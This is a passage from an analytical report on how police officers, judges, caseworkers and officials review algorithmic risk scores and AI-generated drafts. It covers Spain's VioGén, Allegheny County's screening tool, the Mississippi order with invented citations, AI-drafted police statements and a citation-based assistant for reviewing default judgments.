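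Officers can agree with the system's risk level in 95 per cent of cases without deferring to it unduly. Their own judgement already affects the score, because they answer questions such as whether a man's behaviour counts as controlling. An officer who believes a woman is in serious danger may answer the doubtful questions in a way that raises the score, and then has no reason to change the result. And if officers can only raise a level, as Catanzaro's account suggests, those who think it is too high have to keep it, and they count as agreeing in the statistics.

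The figure also has no baseline, because nobody has published how often Spanish officers would have chosen VioGén's level without seeing it. That rate could be high, since judges in Dane County who never saw the PSA's recommendation still matched it 70 per cent of the time.

Sanz Gallardo blames anchoring, along with workload and standard procedures. Anchoring could plausibly affect officers when they decide whether to keep the risk level or when they interview the woman again weeks later. It can't have shaped the first interview, because the officer fills in the form before any level appears.

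Because officers keep VioGén's risk level in 95 per cent of cases, they can correct at most 50 errors in every 1,000 cases. If VioGén were wrong in 100 of those cases, officers would catch at most half of the errors. Its actual error rate is hard to determine. According to the Interior Ministry, about 8 per cent of women rated at negligible risk and 14 per cent of those rated at low risk have reported further harm, but some of those ratings may have been reasonable, since a low risk is not zero.

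### Fifty-five of 98 killings

The *Times* journalists also reviewed reports that a Spanish judicial agency published almost every year from 2010 to 2022. The reports gave the risk levels of 98 women whose partners or former partners later killed them. VioGén had rated 55 of the women as negligible or low risk. Sanz Gallardo gives 55 of 247, but 247 is the ministry's count of all such killings since 2007, and the ministry has declined to release the risk levels for that group.

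A score can carry information even when most of the deaths are among women it rates as fairly safe, as those 55 were. When the *Times* investigated, the system classed about 83 per cent of women with active cases as facing little risk. If that share held throughout the period, the other 17 per cent made up 44 per cent of those killed. By this rough calculation, their death rate was nearly four times that of the women rated at little risk, even though the police were giving them more protection. The ministry objects that some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

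The 55 cases also don't show how often an attentive officer had grounds to raise the risk level. Lobna Hemid reported her husband in January 2022, after he beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. A police report noted that she was tired and wanted to end the interview and go home. Her neighbours told the *Times* that the police hadn't interviewed them. VioGén rated her risk as low, the police accepted the rating, and seven weeks later her husband killed her.

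When a frightened or exhausted woman leaves out the worst of what has happened, the officer's own impression may be wrong in the same way as the score, because both come from the same interview. An officer who agrees with the score is therefore not necessarily deferring to the software. A woman named Luz said that the police repeatedly recorded her as low risk because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell them everything. More scepticism about the software would not have given them the facts she left out. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her level rose to extreme.

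Judges are meant to be a further check, but they may rely on the same risk score. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible risk score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later.

Catanzaro describes a 2018 case in which a mother asked a judge to stop her husband from seeing their two daughters. She had recordings of him threatening that they would all end up dead. The judge refused, partly because VioGén had rated the risk as low, and the father killed both girls. According to the mother's lawyer, VioGén's forms at the time did not reflect a duty under European law to protect children as well as women. The judge therefore used an estimate of the danger to the mother to help decide whether the father could see the children.

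### The overhaul of 2025

The government announced a new version, VioGén 2, in 2025. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk, and officers must enter more information about her. Agencies can share information more easily, and some women will receive a personal protection plan. The government said it had long planned the update.

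Sanz Gallardo sees the reform as an attempt to give officers more room for judgement, and says they can still adapt the system's assessment, at least formally. But the reform mostly changes the score's inputs and consequences, not how an officer departs from it. Neither The Star nor Sanz Gallardo reports whether officers can now lower a risk level as well as raise it, or how often they agree with the new version's score. Dropping the bottom label will help only if the women who would have received it now get more protection than before.

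### Basque judges and a score without reasons

The Basque police use a different tool, the EPV-R, which scores 20 items about the couple, the violence and the man accused of it. Officers can raise its rating but not lower it. Since 2010, judges in the region have also received the result when deciding whether to order a man to stay away from his partner.

*Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2022) reports an interview with one of these Basque judges. The court receives the score without the answers behind it, and the judge had repeatedly tried and failed to find out what it was based on. The judge also doesn't learn when the police have left items blank, which the tool fills in with an average. Unlike a bail judge, who can check most of the PSA's nine factors against the file, a Basque judge can only accept the score or set it aside, while the defence lawyer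 argues that a low rating makes protection unnecessary.

In the 1,081 cases that the developers used to build the original version, the tool's high-risk cutoff of 10 points missed 140 of the 269 severe cases and wrongly labelled 151 of the 812 less severe cases as severe. A cutoff of 6 would have missed only about 45 severe cases but raised about 444 false alarms. Some of the 140 missed cases would have received a "moderate" rating, which starts at 5 points, so a judge would not have seen all of them as low risk. The developers already knew how severe each case was, so these figures do not show how well the tool predicts later violence. Valdivia and colleagues found no equivalent figures for the revised version now in use.

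A judge can still override the tool's rating. In one 2018 case, the tool rated a man as low risk although he had been stalking his former wife and daughter and had previously been under a restraining order. The judge disregarded the rating and treated the risk as high. The facts that justified the override were in the police report, alongside the score. The researchers have no count of how often Basque judges override the tool.

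### A correction undone in Catalonia

Catalan prisons have used a risk score called RisCanvi since 2009. When a prisoner asks for parole or a more open regime, the judge receives a report from the prison's staff, and RisCanvi supplies part of it (Pascual, 2021). According to Singh and Castillo (2026), a logistic regression combines 20 facts that can't change, such as the prisoner's age at the first offence, with 23 that can, such as drug use, and rates the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high. Psychologists, social workers and lawyers then use the rating in their own evaluations.

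These staff have a lot of freedom in their decisions. *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión* (2025) reports that prison treatment boards make thousands of decisions a year on leave and classification, and that critics consider the legislation too vague about how to judge a prisoner's progress. Staff also have many wrong predictions to correct. El Periódico (2021) reported that RisCanvi, Catalonia's prison risk tool, had predicted reoffending for 42.7 per cent of the people who did not reoffend. The head of Catalonia's rehabilitation service said in the same article that human review lets staff correct the predictions and remove any cultural or ethnic bias.

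*Informe Tiresias* (2024), by Dribia Data Research, is an official audit of the algorithm. Singh and Castillo report that the auditors found a high rate of missed reoffenders and a significant difference in false alarms between Spanish nationals and foreigners. An audit of the algorithm alone can't show whether staff remove that difference, as the official claimed, or add to it.

The best evidence on accuracy comes from a 2025 user study by Portela and colleagues. According to Singh and Castillo's summary, assessments were most accurate when trained professionals followed a structured method but could overrule the model. Both experts and lay people tended to overestimate the risk of reoffending. The study supports letting staff override the model, but it does not measure how overrides affect accuracy in Catalan prisons. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who co-wrote the study, also helped create RisCanvi.

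If experts tend to overestimate risk, their decisions to lower a score deserve particular attention. Singh and Castillo cite a March 2026 article by Jiménez Arandia in the newspaper *Público* about several prisoners whom RisCanvi had rated as high risk. Prison staff lowered the ratings and explained why. Prosecutors then cited the original scores to oppose release in parole proceedings.

If the staff were right, a researcher measuring how often errors were caught inside the prison would count such cases as corrected. But the rejected score still went on to the hearing, where it could influence the outcome. There is no count of these cases, and the prosecutors may sometimes have had other good grounds to object. But a correction by prison staff may not protect the prisoner if the original score stays in the file for the next official to use.

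### A fault in Allegheny County

Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses public records on everyone involved to predict whether a child will be the subject of another report, and whether the county will place the child outside the home. The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. If any child scores at least 18 for placement, the tool marks the call for "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

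The county later discovered that database queries had sometimes returned zeros in place of real records, so workers had seen some wrong scores, though most were only slightly off. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have shown. This let them study how staff respond to errors in real cases, where planting errors would be unethical.

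Workers investigated 66 per cent of the calls with a mandatory flag, but 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They did better when scores were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the investigated calls that should have scored higher led to services for the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated calls.

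The workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. Someone who decides only from the phone call and the records, without looking at the scores, will also depart from wrong scores more often than from right ones. The judge in the earlier example ignored every score and still had a catch rate of 85 per cent.

The workers did not ignore the tool altogether, however. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a fuller analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova under the same main title, found that after the tool arrived, workers investigated 77 per cent of the calls that merited a flag, up from 65 per cent, and 49 per cent of other calls, down from 61 per cent. But once the researchers accounted for the flag, the link between scores and decisions was on average no stronger than before.

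The second analysis also weakens the first. The fault did not strike at random. A false zero affects a score only if the family has something on record, so the calls with scores that were too low may have been riskier in ways that workers could hear on the phone. These calls often led to services, which fits that explanation.

The evidence on mistaken flags is also thin, since the researchers counted only 41 calls with mistaken flags. These calls had about 2.4 times the odds of an investigation compared with similar calls that had no flag, but the result did not meet the researchers' strict standard for significance (p = 0.02). Workers may well have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still investigated some families because of them.

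Fogliato and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the highest-scoring calls, keeping the total number the same.

| Share of calls investigated | Calls involving Black children | Other calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

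Workers using the tool produced a smaller racial gap than the tool would have alone, but the gap was no smaller than in their own earlier decisions. They narrowed the tool's gap because their decisions also depended on facts other than the score, not because they followed the score more readily for one group than for the other. The pattern was similar for poor neighbourhoods. Workers with the tool investigated 58 per cent of calls from these neighbourhoods and 57 per cent of other calls, while the tool alone would have investigated 65 and 54 per cent.

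The simulation used the scores the faulty system displayed, so a working tool might have produced a different gap. A smaller gap also does not by itself mean that investigations reached more of the children who needed them.

Most importantly, the fault was unusual because workers could still look up the correct records in the database. When a model runs as designed but misjudges a family, there is no such mismatch to find between the records and the data used for the score.

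### What caseworkers say about a score

Decision records can't show whether anyone looked at a score or discussed it. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be placed outside the home within two years. Teams with access to the score opened it only after they had reviewed the family's history and the new report, discussed them, and reached a view.

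The teams paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. One caseworker called a score of 12 "very neutral" and didn't know what it meant. Ignoring the middle scores may be sensible, because the predicted risk differed only moderately among them. The screen also displayed the predicted placement rate for each score, from under 5 per cent for scores below 9 to 35 per cent for a score of 20, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. They had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them what level of risk called for an investigation.

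Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a score that matched the team's own assessment. When a score differed from their assessment, the caseworkers looked for faults in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past, reacted too strongly to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context.

Some of this criticism was sound, because the tool did not use the new report, so its score could not reflect that a child had just been hurt. Other criticisms were guesses about how the tool worked. Caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, but the tool did not use criminal records. The teams' criticism resembles selective adherence, except that they were protecting a decision they had just made rather than a stereotype.

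The score changed only two decisions. In both, the team had decided not to investigate, then reconsidered after seeing a high score (16 and 20). In another case, a team closed a report despite a score of 19. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between scores and decisions, but their sample was small. Their estimate does not rule out that a report scoring 20 has three times the odds of being investigated as a report scoring 1. They also had no data on what later happened to the children, so they could not tell whether the teams were right to dismiss the scores. The caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, which may have made them discuss cases more thoroughly than usual.

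A much larger study also found small effects. Because of a technical limit, screening teams in a county in the western United States could see a similar score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, analysed about 130,000 records, each covering one child in one report. They conclude that access to the score slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and moved some other cases to a less intrusive track. The effects faded over time, as they did among judges in Virginia.

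This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. Morning and afternoon teams saw somewhat different reports, and for the period before the tool was introduced, the researchers did not know which meetings had taken place in the morning.

### Time, information and the cost of disagreeing

These settings differ in almost everything that might affect a reviewer.

| Setting | Time per case | Information besides the score | What an override involves | Observed response |
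|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, police | At least a couple of hours to take a report | Interview, databases, witnesses | Raising the level by hand, which calls for more protection | About 95% of levels kept |
| EPV-R, judges | No figure | Police report and hearing, but not the answers behind the score | Ruling against a score that a lawyer may cite | One documented override |
| RisCanvi, prison staff | No figure | Staff's own evaluation of the prisoner | Giving a justification | Reports of lowered scores, no rate |
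| Allegheny, call workers | No figure | Phone call and full records | A supervisor's approval, for flagged calls | 34% of flagged calls closed |
| Douglas County, teams | About 12 minutes | New report, family history, discussion | No formal step | Two decisions changed to fit the score |
| Western county, teams | Up to four reports in an hour | New report, family history, discussion | No formal step | Small effects that faded |

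Spanish officers override their tool 5 per cent of the time and Allegheny's call workers 34 per cent, but the gap doesn't show that the officers defer more. The Spanish figure covers every level of risk, while the American one covers only the calls that the tool rated most serious. The overrides also go in opposite directions, since officers raise a level that they think is too low and call workers close a case that the tool recommended opening.

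That difference makes it harder to say where an override takes more work. The procedure is more demanding in Allegheny, where the worker has to persuade a supervisor. But closing a call spares the county an investigation, whereas raising a woman's risk level in Spain commits the police to patrols and checks, and some officers there are each responsible for more than 100 victims. If reviewers respond to all the work an override creates, and not just the paperwork, the incentive account would predict fewer overrides in Spain, though nobody has tested this.

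The table also cannot show whether more time helps. VioGén has the longest encounters and the highest known agreement rate, but officers spend those hours gathering answers, and there is no record of how long they spend considering the result.

The data do support some comparisons within a single setting. In Allegheny, the same workers responded differently to correct and incorrect scores, and their decisions changed when they began using the tool. In the western county, morning and afternoon teams worked under the same rules, so comparing them is reasonable, though imperfect.

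De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect that Allegheny's workers did well because they could still see the original records and had learned to read them before the tool existed. The Spanish cases make this more plausible, since the officer there often knows only what went into the form, and the Basque judge can't see the form. But Allegheny never tested this by withholding the records from some workers to see whether they missed more errors.

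## Generated text in courts and police work

A bail judge who doubts a risk score of 5 can look at the defendant's record and consider whether 3 would be fairer. When a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, drafts an order, the judge has to check a whole text instead of one number. The draft may run to ten pages and make a hundred statements about the parties, the evidence and the law, any of which may be wrong.

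If a draft contains 100 statements and each has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the rest, the draft has a 37 per cent chance of being free of errors. If exactly one statement is false and the judge checks ten at random, there is a one in ten chance of finding it.

A language model writes an invented citation in the same confident form as a real one, so the text doesn't show a checker where to look for errors. A clerk, by contrast, may leave a question mark beside a case they couldn't find. Thorne, in *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI*, adds that asking the system how it reached an answer doesn't help much, because the explanation may be generated text too.

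A draft also sets out what the reviewer will consider. If it leaves out the defendant's best argument, the judge reads a one-sided account, even though every sentence can be accurate and nothing in the text prompts the judge to look for what is missing. The agreement rate is even less informative for drafts than for scores, because a judge who changes forty words and signs has neither accepted the draft nor clearly overridden it.

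Checking generated text is easy when the reviewer already knows what it should say, but few reviewers know that for a whole document. In 2023 Lord Justice Birss, an English appeal judge, said he had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and had put the paragraph in a judgment. According to The Independent's *Judge admits using ‘jolly useful’ ChatGPT to write court ruling*, he was about to write the same paragraph himself and could tell it was acceptable.

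### The Mississippi order

On 20 July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order blocking a new state law that restricts diversity programmes in schools and universities. Wingate (2025) later explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search and writing tool, to compile public information from the case file as a basis for the draft order.

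PJ Media's *October's Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a hostile opinion column, quotes the appeal court's list of the order's errors. The order mentioned eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and relied on declarations from four people who did not exist or had never taken part in the case. It also misquoted the law and attributed to it the closure of college programmes that apparently did not exist. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, listed much the same errors in a letter asking Wingate about them.

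Anyone who compared the order with the complaint could have found the extra parties. Wingate's chambers normally put each draft through several levels of review, including AI-based citation-checking software whose results the clerks verify. According to Wingate, none of this happened, because the order that went on the docket was an early draft. He doesn't say in the letter whether he had read it.

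The next check worked, at least in part. Magnolia Tribune's *Judge Wingate admits mistake in use of AI in drafting order* (2025) reports that both sides in the case noticed factual errors in the order. The state asked for a correction, the plaintiffs did not object, and on 23 July Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from public view.

But the replacement order cited a ruling that does not exist, according to *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026). The accidental release of an early draft explains only the first order, because chambers issued the second after learning that the text was unreliable. In August, Wingate granted a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law, and incorporated the replacement order into it by reference, which put the faulty text into a third document.

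On 22 October 2026, fifteen months after the first order, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals vacated the injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch* and sent the case to a different judge. The panel called the restraining order a "botch job", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026).

It is harder to establish whether the generated text changed Wingate's decision. According to News From The States, the lawyer defending the order at the appeal hearing accepted that the errors were serious but said that AI had not told Wingate to grant it. Wingate had called the mistakes "clerical" and said that they did not affect his core reasoning. The panel objected that he had never explained why the order contained irrelevant material, or why it was still justified without that material.

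The panel also found the legal analysis poor. Wingate had cited only two cases on free speech and dismissed the Supreme Court's test, but a judge could make these errors without AI. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) quotes the panel's remark that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law. Determining whether the judge or the AI was responsible would require a record of what Wingate thought before he saw the draft, like the view the Colorado caseworkers reached before opening the risk score, but no such record exists for this order.

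Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and staff to print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it. The printing rule is probably the stronger one, because nobody can print a case that doesn't exist and the judge can easily see if one is missing, but it won't catch a declaration from an imaginary witness. A second reviewer may help less than expected, since Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone.

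### Other orders, and what the counts leave out

Three weeks before the Mississippi order, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, also issued an opinion containing errors, in a securities case. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases, quoted passages that those rulings did not contain, and attributed statements to the wrong people, according to The Washington Times (2025). AI Incident Database's *Incident 1252* records that staff in his chambers had used ChatGPT. Both judges said the usual review had not taken place, as MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* reports.

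According to Dechert, an Oklahoma state judge admitted to a state investigator that he had done research with ChatGPT and that one of his orders cited two invented cases. He had written the order himself rather than working from a clerk's draft, so the error would be caught before the order was issued only if he looked up the cases. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Order Adopting New Procedural Rule* concerns AI in court filings. In a separate opinion attached to it, Presiding Judge Lumpkin points out that a lawyer who signs a document already certifies that its citations are correct. This certification makes the lawyer responsible for the citations, but it does not show whether the lawyer checked them.

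According to Global News, the newspaper *La Presse* reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge's decision cited case law that did not exist. This raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI, but that has not been confirmed.

Invented text can also reach a judge through someone else's draft. A Georgia trial judge denied a new trial to a defendant named Payne, who had been convicted of murder. On appeal, the state's chief justice said the order cited at least five cases that don't exist and at least five more that don't support the point at issue. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order* (2026), the judge had apparently copied these citations from the prosecutor's proposed order. The chief justice noted that the invented cases were already in the prosecutor's first brief against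 a new trial. The trial judge therefore had at least two chances to look them up, and may not have known that AI was involved.

England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) had a similar problem in an extradition case. One of its documents cited two non-existent cases, and a second repeated them before anyone raised the matter. Rowe, in *CPS caught citing ‘non-existent’ cases after lawyer uses AI, judge says*, reports that the CPS thought AI was the likely source but said the critical failing was that the reviewing lawyer had not checked. The CPS then examined 78 other cases linked to that lawyer and found nothing of concern, which is reassuring about that lawyer but is little evidence about others. The other participants' checking worked in this case, because the errors came to light before the hearing.

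Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such incidents. In October 2025 it listed three American judges and 118 cases involving lawyers, according to The Washington Times. By February 2026 it listed 239 American cases involving lawyers, as the Fifth Circuit (2026) noted in an order about another lawyer's fabrications. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which draws on a *Guardian* report.

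These figures show that the problem is real and that people keep finding new cases, but they cannot show how often reviewers check drafts properly. If ten faulty orders become public, reviewers might have corrected 99 per cent of 1,000 faulty drafts, or only half of 20. The rise from 118 to 239 could come from more careless use of AI, from opponents who have learned to look for it, or from both.

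The counts also over-represent the errors that are easiest to prove. Anyone with a legal database can show within minutes that a case doesn't exist. A draft that cites real cases but omits the most relevant one may never be recorded as an incident, although the omission could affect the result more.

### Police statements and reports

The English case of *R v Jerome Gibson*, which the Court of Appeal decided in September 2026, involved this kind of slant. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) describes how a police officer used Microsoft's Copilot to prepare a victim's personal statement, which tells the court how a crime has affected someone. The officer uploaded the transcript of the victim's interview and asked for the most impactful statement possible. He quoted the sentencing guideline, said he wanted the case to meet its category for higher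 harm, and asked for a text that would make a judge weep.

The statement drew on what the victim had said, so a search for invented facts would have found little. The fault was in the selection and emphasis, where the software had followed the officer's request. He had no wish to correct the result, and the Crown relied on the statement in court.

The sentencing judge noticed, treated the text as rhetoric, and relied on only two facts from the victim's interview: that the attacker wore a balaclava, and that she feared he meant to kill her. The Court of Appeal accepted that the statement had not increased the 44-month sentence and rejected that ground of appeal, though it called the officer's conduct "deplorable" and said no court should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way.

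The human check worked here because the judge could separate the facts in the interview from the way the statement presented them. But he had still read a text written to move him. The court's conclusion assumes that he could put that aside, the same assumption about judges as in *Loomis*. Nobody can compare his sentence with the one he would have passed without the statement. CBS News' *Sentence tossed after man killed in 2021 "speaks" in AI video* reports that an American court, by contrast, threw out a killer's sentence after a family used AI to make a video in which the dead man seemed to speak at the sentencing.

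Some police use of AI may go on for a long time before anyone reviews it. Derbyshire's force let officers use Copilot from May 2025 to draft reports and summarise information, as long as they entered no operational, sensitive or personal data. Such a condition is a weak safeguard if nobody inspects what officers type. The police watchdog for England and Wales is investigating allegations that a detective entered such data and used the tool to create policy decisions, assess risk and justify his choices (IOPC, 2026). The investigation covers thirteen months of use, ending when an internal review led the force to refer the matter. Thorne reports that the authorities are also reviewing several rape convictions because the detective allegedly used a chatbot to write paperwork meant to influence charging decisions. He has not been charged, and the allegations may prove wrong.

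In another of Thorne's examples, West Midlands Police used a false account from Copilot when preparing material on a proposal to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters from a football match. The account described disorder at an earlier match that was never played. Checking the fixture list would have exposed the error.

Police forces in England and Wales have now been advised to pause some uses of generative AI in criminal justice work, including the preparation of court statements. Thorne points out that careful checking uses up part of the time the software saves. Suppose an officer needs 30 minutes to write a statement, and a tool drafts one in two minutes. If the draft makes 20 factual claims and each takes a minute to check against the recording, the officer saves eight minutes by checking every claim and 28 minutes by checking none.

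A police force that judges a statement-drafting tool by time saved will rate it most highly where officers check least, because checking takes time. A useful trial also has to compare the finished statements with the recordings and count the remaining errors. Counting edits is a poor substitute. An officer who changes nothing may have found the draft correct or may not have read it, and one who polishes the style may miss a wrong date. It would help if some officers wrote down what they remembered before seeing the draft, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the draft changed their account.

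### A tool that cites its evidence

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the review of default judgments in debt cases. When a company sues someone over a debt and the person doesn't respond, the court can rule for the company by default, after staff have checked that the company's paperwork meets the law's requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied this work at the Superior Court of Los Angeles, where only 6 per cent of debt defendants respond. Staff there review up to 30,000 requests a year and have about four minutes for each.

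Court reviewers miss many errors even without AI. Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to re-examine 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4 per cent, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, and in 10 per cent the court should have reduced the amount. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, and the court had rejected none of the six. Any new tool should be compared with this record rather than with an ideal reviewer.

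The team built an assistant that works through the legal requirements one at a time. It finds the pages of the case file that seem relevant, and a language model picks out the quotations and tables that relate to the requirement. Ordinary software then searches the original file for each one and discards any it can't find. The model then writes a recommendation, "satisfied" or "not satisfied", and an explanation that cites the remaining passages. The reviewer can open the original page and see the passage highlighted.

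Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training and then reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. All of them used the same checklist, but only a randomly chosen group saw the assistant's output. Students who saw it judged about 94 per cent of requirements correctly, compared with about 88 per cent for those who didn't, and took a quarter less time. The assistant alone would have scored about 93 per cent, slightly below the students who used it, though that difference could be due to chance.

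The largest fall in errors, 62 per cent, was on the balance that the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Readers can use the rates that Worledge and colleagues report to work out what kinds of error the students made. The table covers the five requirements on which some cases were defective, with 204 reviews in each group.

| Requirement | Defects missed, without AI | Defects missed, with AI | Valid claims rejected, without AI | Valid claims rejected, with AI |
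|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance at write-off | 3 | 2 | 26 | 9 |
| Last payment date and time limit | 3 | 1 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 6 | 7 | 25 | 9 |
| Who has owned the debt | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
| Amount matches the complaint | 7 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 14 | 128 | 70 |

The assistant removed 18 errors on the write-off balance, of which 17 were rejections of valid claims and one was a missed defect. Across all five requirements, wrong rejections fell by 58 and missed defects by eight. Checking the amount against the complaint accounted for six of the eight fewer missed defects, but wrong rejections on that check rose by five.

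The result is less relevant to Los Angeles than it first appears, because unaided students rejected too much and the court rejects hardly anything. The court therefore needs a tool that finds more defects, and the evidence that the assistant does so is weak. Worledge and colleagues warn that some of the changes in defects found reflect only one or two cases. Still, the assistant made students quicker and more accurate without making them miss more defects overall, which a simple theory of automation bias would not predict.

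Some students deferred too much to the assistant. On most requirements, assisted students accepted a few wrong recommendations in cases that unaided students had decided correctly. But they caught most of the assistant's errors, and its recommendations improved their decisions overall.

The citations probably explain much of this. A case file averages 55 pages, and reading one highlighted line is far quicker than finding it. In the terms of the incentive account, a citation reduces the effort of checking, so checking is worthwhile even when errors are rare. The time savings were largest and most reliable on requirements that make the reviewer search many pages for a particular fact. The software also searches for each quotation, which rules out the kind of invention that got into the Mississippi order. The reviewer still has to check whether a real quotation supports the conclusion, which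 some of the citations in Georgia did not.

The experiment compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it can't show how much the citations alone contributed. In an earlier experiment, which Worledge and colleagues describe, Nielsen and colleagues gave 206 law students either AI summaries of legal complaints or AI highlighting in the text. Highlighting cut the time by 30 per cent with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Both results favour tools that send the reviewer back to the original document.

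Court staff might respond differently. They know the work better than the students did, but they have four minutes instead of ten and no standard checklist. Worledge and colleagues suggest that unaided reviewers would miss more under such pressure, which would make the assistant more valuable. Reviewers with four minutes might also stop opening the citations.

### Rules for judges in Quebec and in England and Wales

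Quebec's courts responded to their uncertain case by issuing guidelines for every judge in the province, from the municipal courts to the Court of Appeal. According to Global News, judges may use generative AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, for some administrative work, and to find information in sources they specify. They may not use it for legal reasoning, to assess evidence or credibility, to decide a case, or to draft the parts of a decision that cover these matters. They must verify its output and cannot blame the tool for an error.

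This approach addresses the agenda-setting problem directly, because judges must do the reasoning before they give the software any text. In practice the permission is limited. The courts have no approved secure tool, and under the guidelines judges should not give AI tools their draft judgments or notes on current cases, which are the texts they would most often want to revise.

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* mainly covers how the institution adopts AI. It guides senior judges and officials on training, pilots and governance, and complements separate guidance for individual judges. It describes a "cautious but positive" approach in which AI may support judicial decisions but not replace them, subject to strict safeguards and robust testing.

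Quebec's rules would have prohibited the Mississippi clerk's use of Perplexity, and probably also the paragraph that Birss took from ChatGPT, since it summarised the law. They would allow the default judgment assistant to find the relevant page, because that is a search of specified sources, but its recommendation that the evidence satisfies a requirement comes close to assessing evidence. If Quebec applied the same rules to court staff, the staff could probably use the assistant's highlighted quotations but not its recommendations.

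That may be a good compromise, since the highlights could account for most of the benefit, but nobody has tested the assistant in that form. The English policy would allow a pilot to test it. Researchers could establish the right answers in a set of old cases, as Worledge and colleagues did, then give some reviewers only the quotations and others both the quotations and the recommendations, with four minutes for each case.

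## Officials and legislators who use AI to make or check policy

The law students who checked debt claims had a case file that showed whether each claim was valid. But an official who reads an AI summary of 50,000 comments on the water industry can check it only against the comments, which the summary was meant to save the official from reading.

Policy oversight means drafting rules, weighing public comments, auditing programmes or holding an administration to account. Mistakes here are harder to notice than in a bail court, where a defendant released by mistake may miss a court date. A bad rule rarely produces one event that proves it was bad, and it can affect everyone who claims a benefit or drives a car. An official may also see only what an AI system selected, while a bail judge can open the file behind a risk score.

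American agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their latest inventory, 445 of them "high-impact" (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Some of these tools, and similar ones in Britain, now sort public comments, draft rules, write briefings and pick out programmes to cut.

### Sorting responses to a consultation

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Officials usually read a sample, write a list of themes, and then read every response and mark which themes it mentions. The government's Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to do most of this. It proposes themes, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model labels each response.

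Officials are supposed to check both steps. When the UK government announced the results of Consult's first live test, it promised that officials would "always review the themes" and how the tool sorted responses into them. *Insights*, the Incubator's list of its evaluations, describes sessions in which 144 members of the public discussed Consult and welcomed its built-in human oversight.

The first live test of Consult used a Scottish consultation on procedures such as botox and fillers. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that six officials divided the responses between them. They saw each response with Consult's labels already ticked and could change them. They left the labels unchanged for 60 per cent of responses and spent a median of 23 seconds on each response.

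Evaluators of these tools usually report an F₁ score, which combines two shares:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the person also chose, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the tool found. If the tool gives a response the label A and the person gives it the labels A and C, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F₁ is 0.67.

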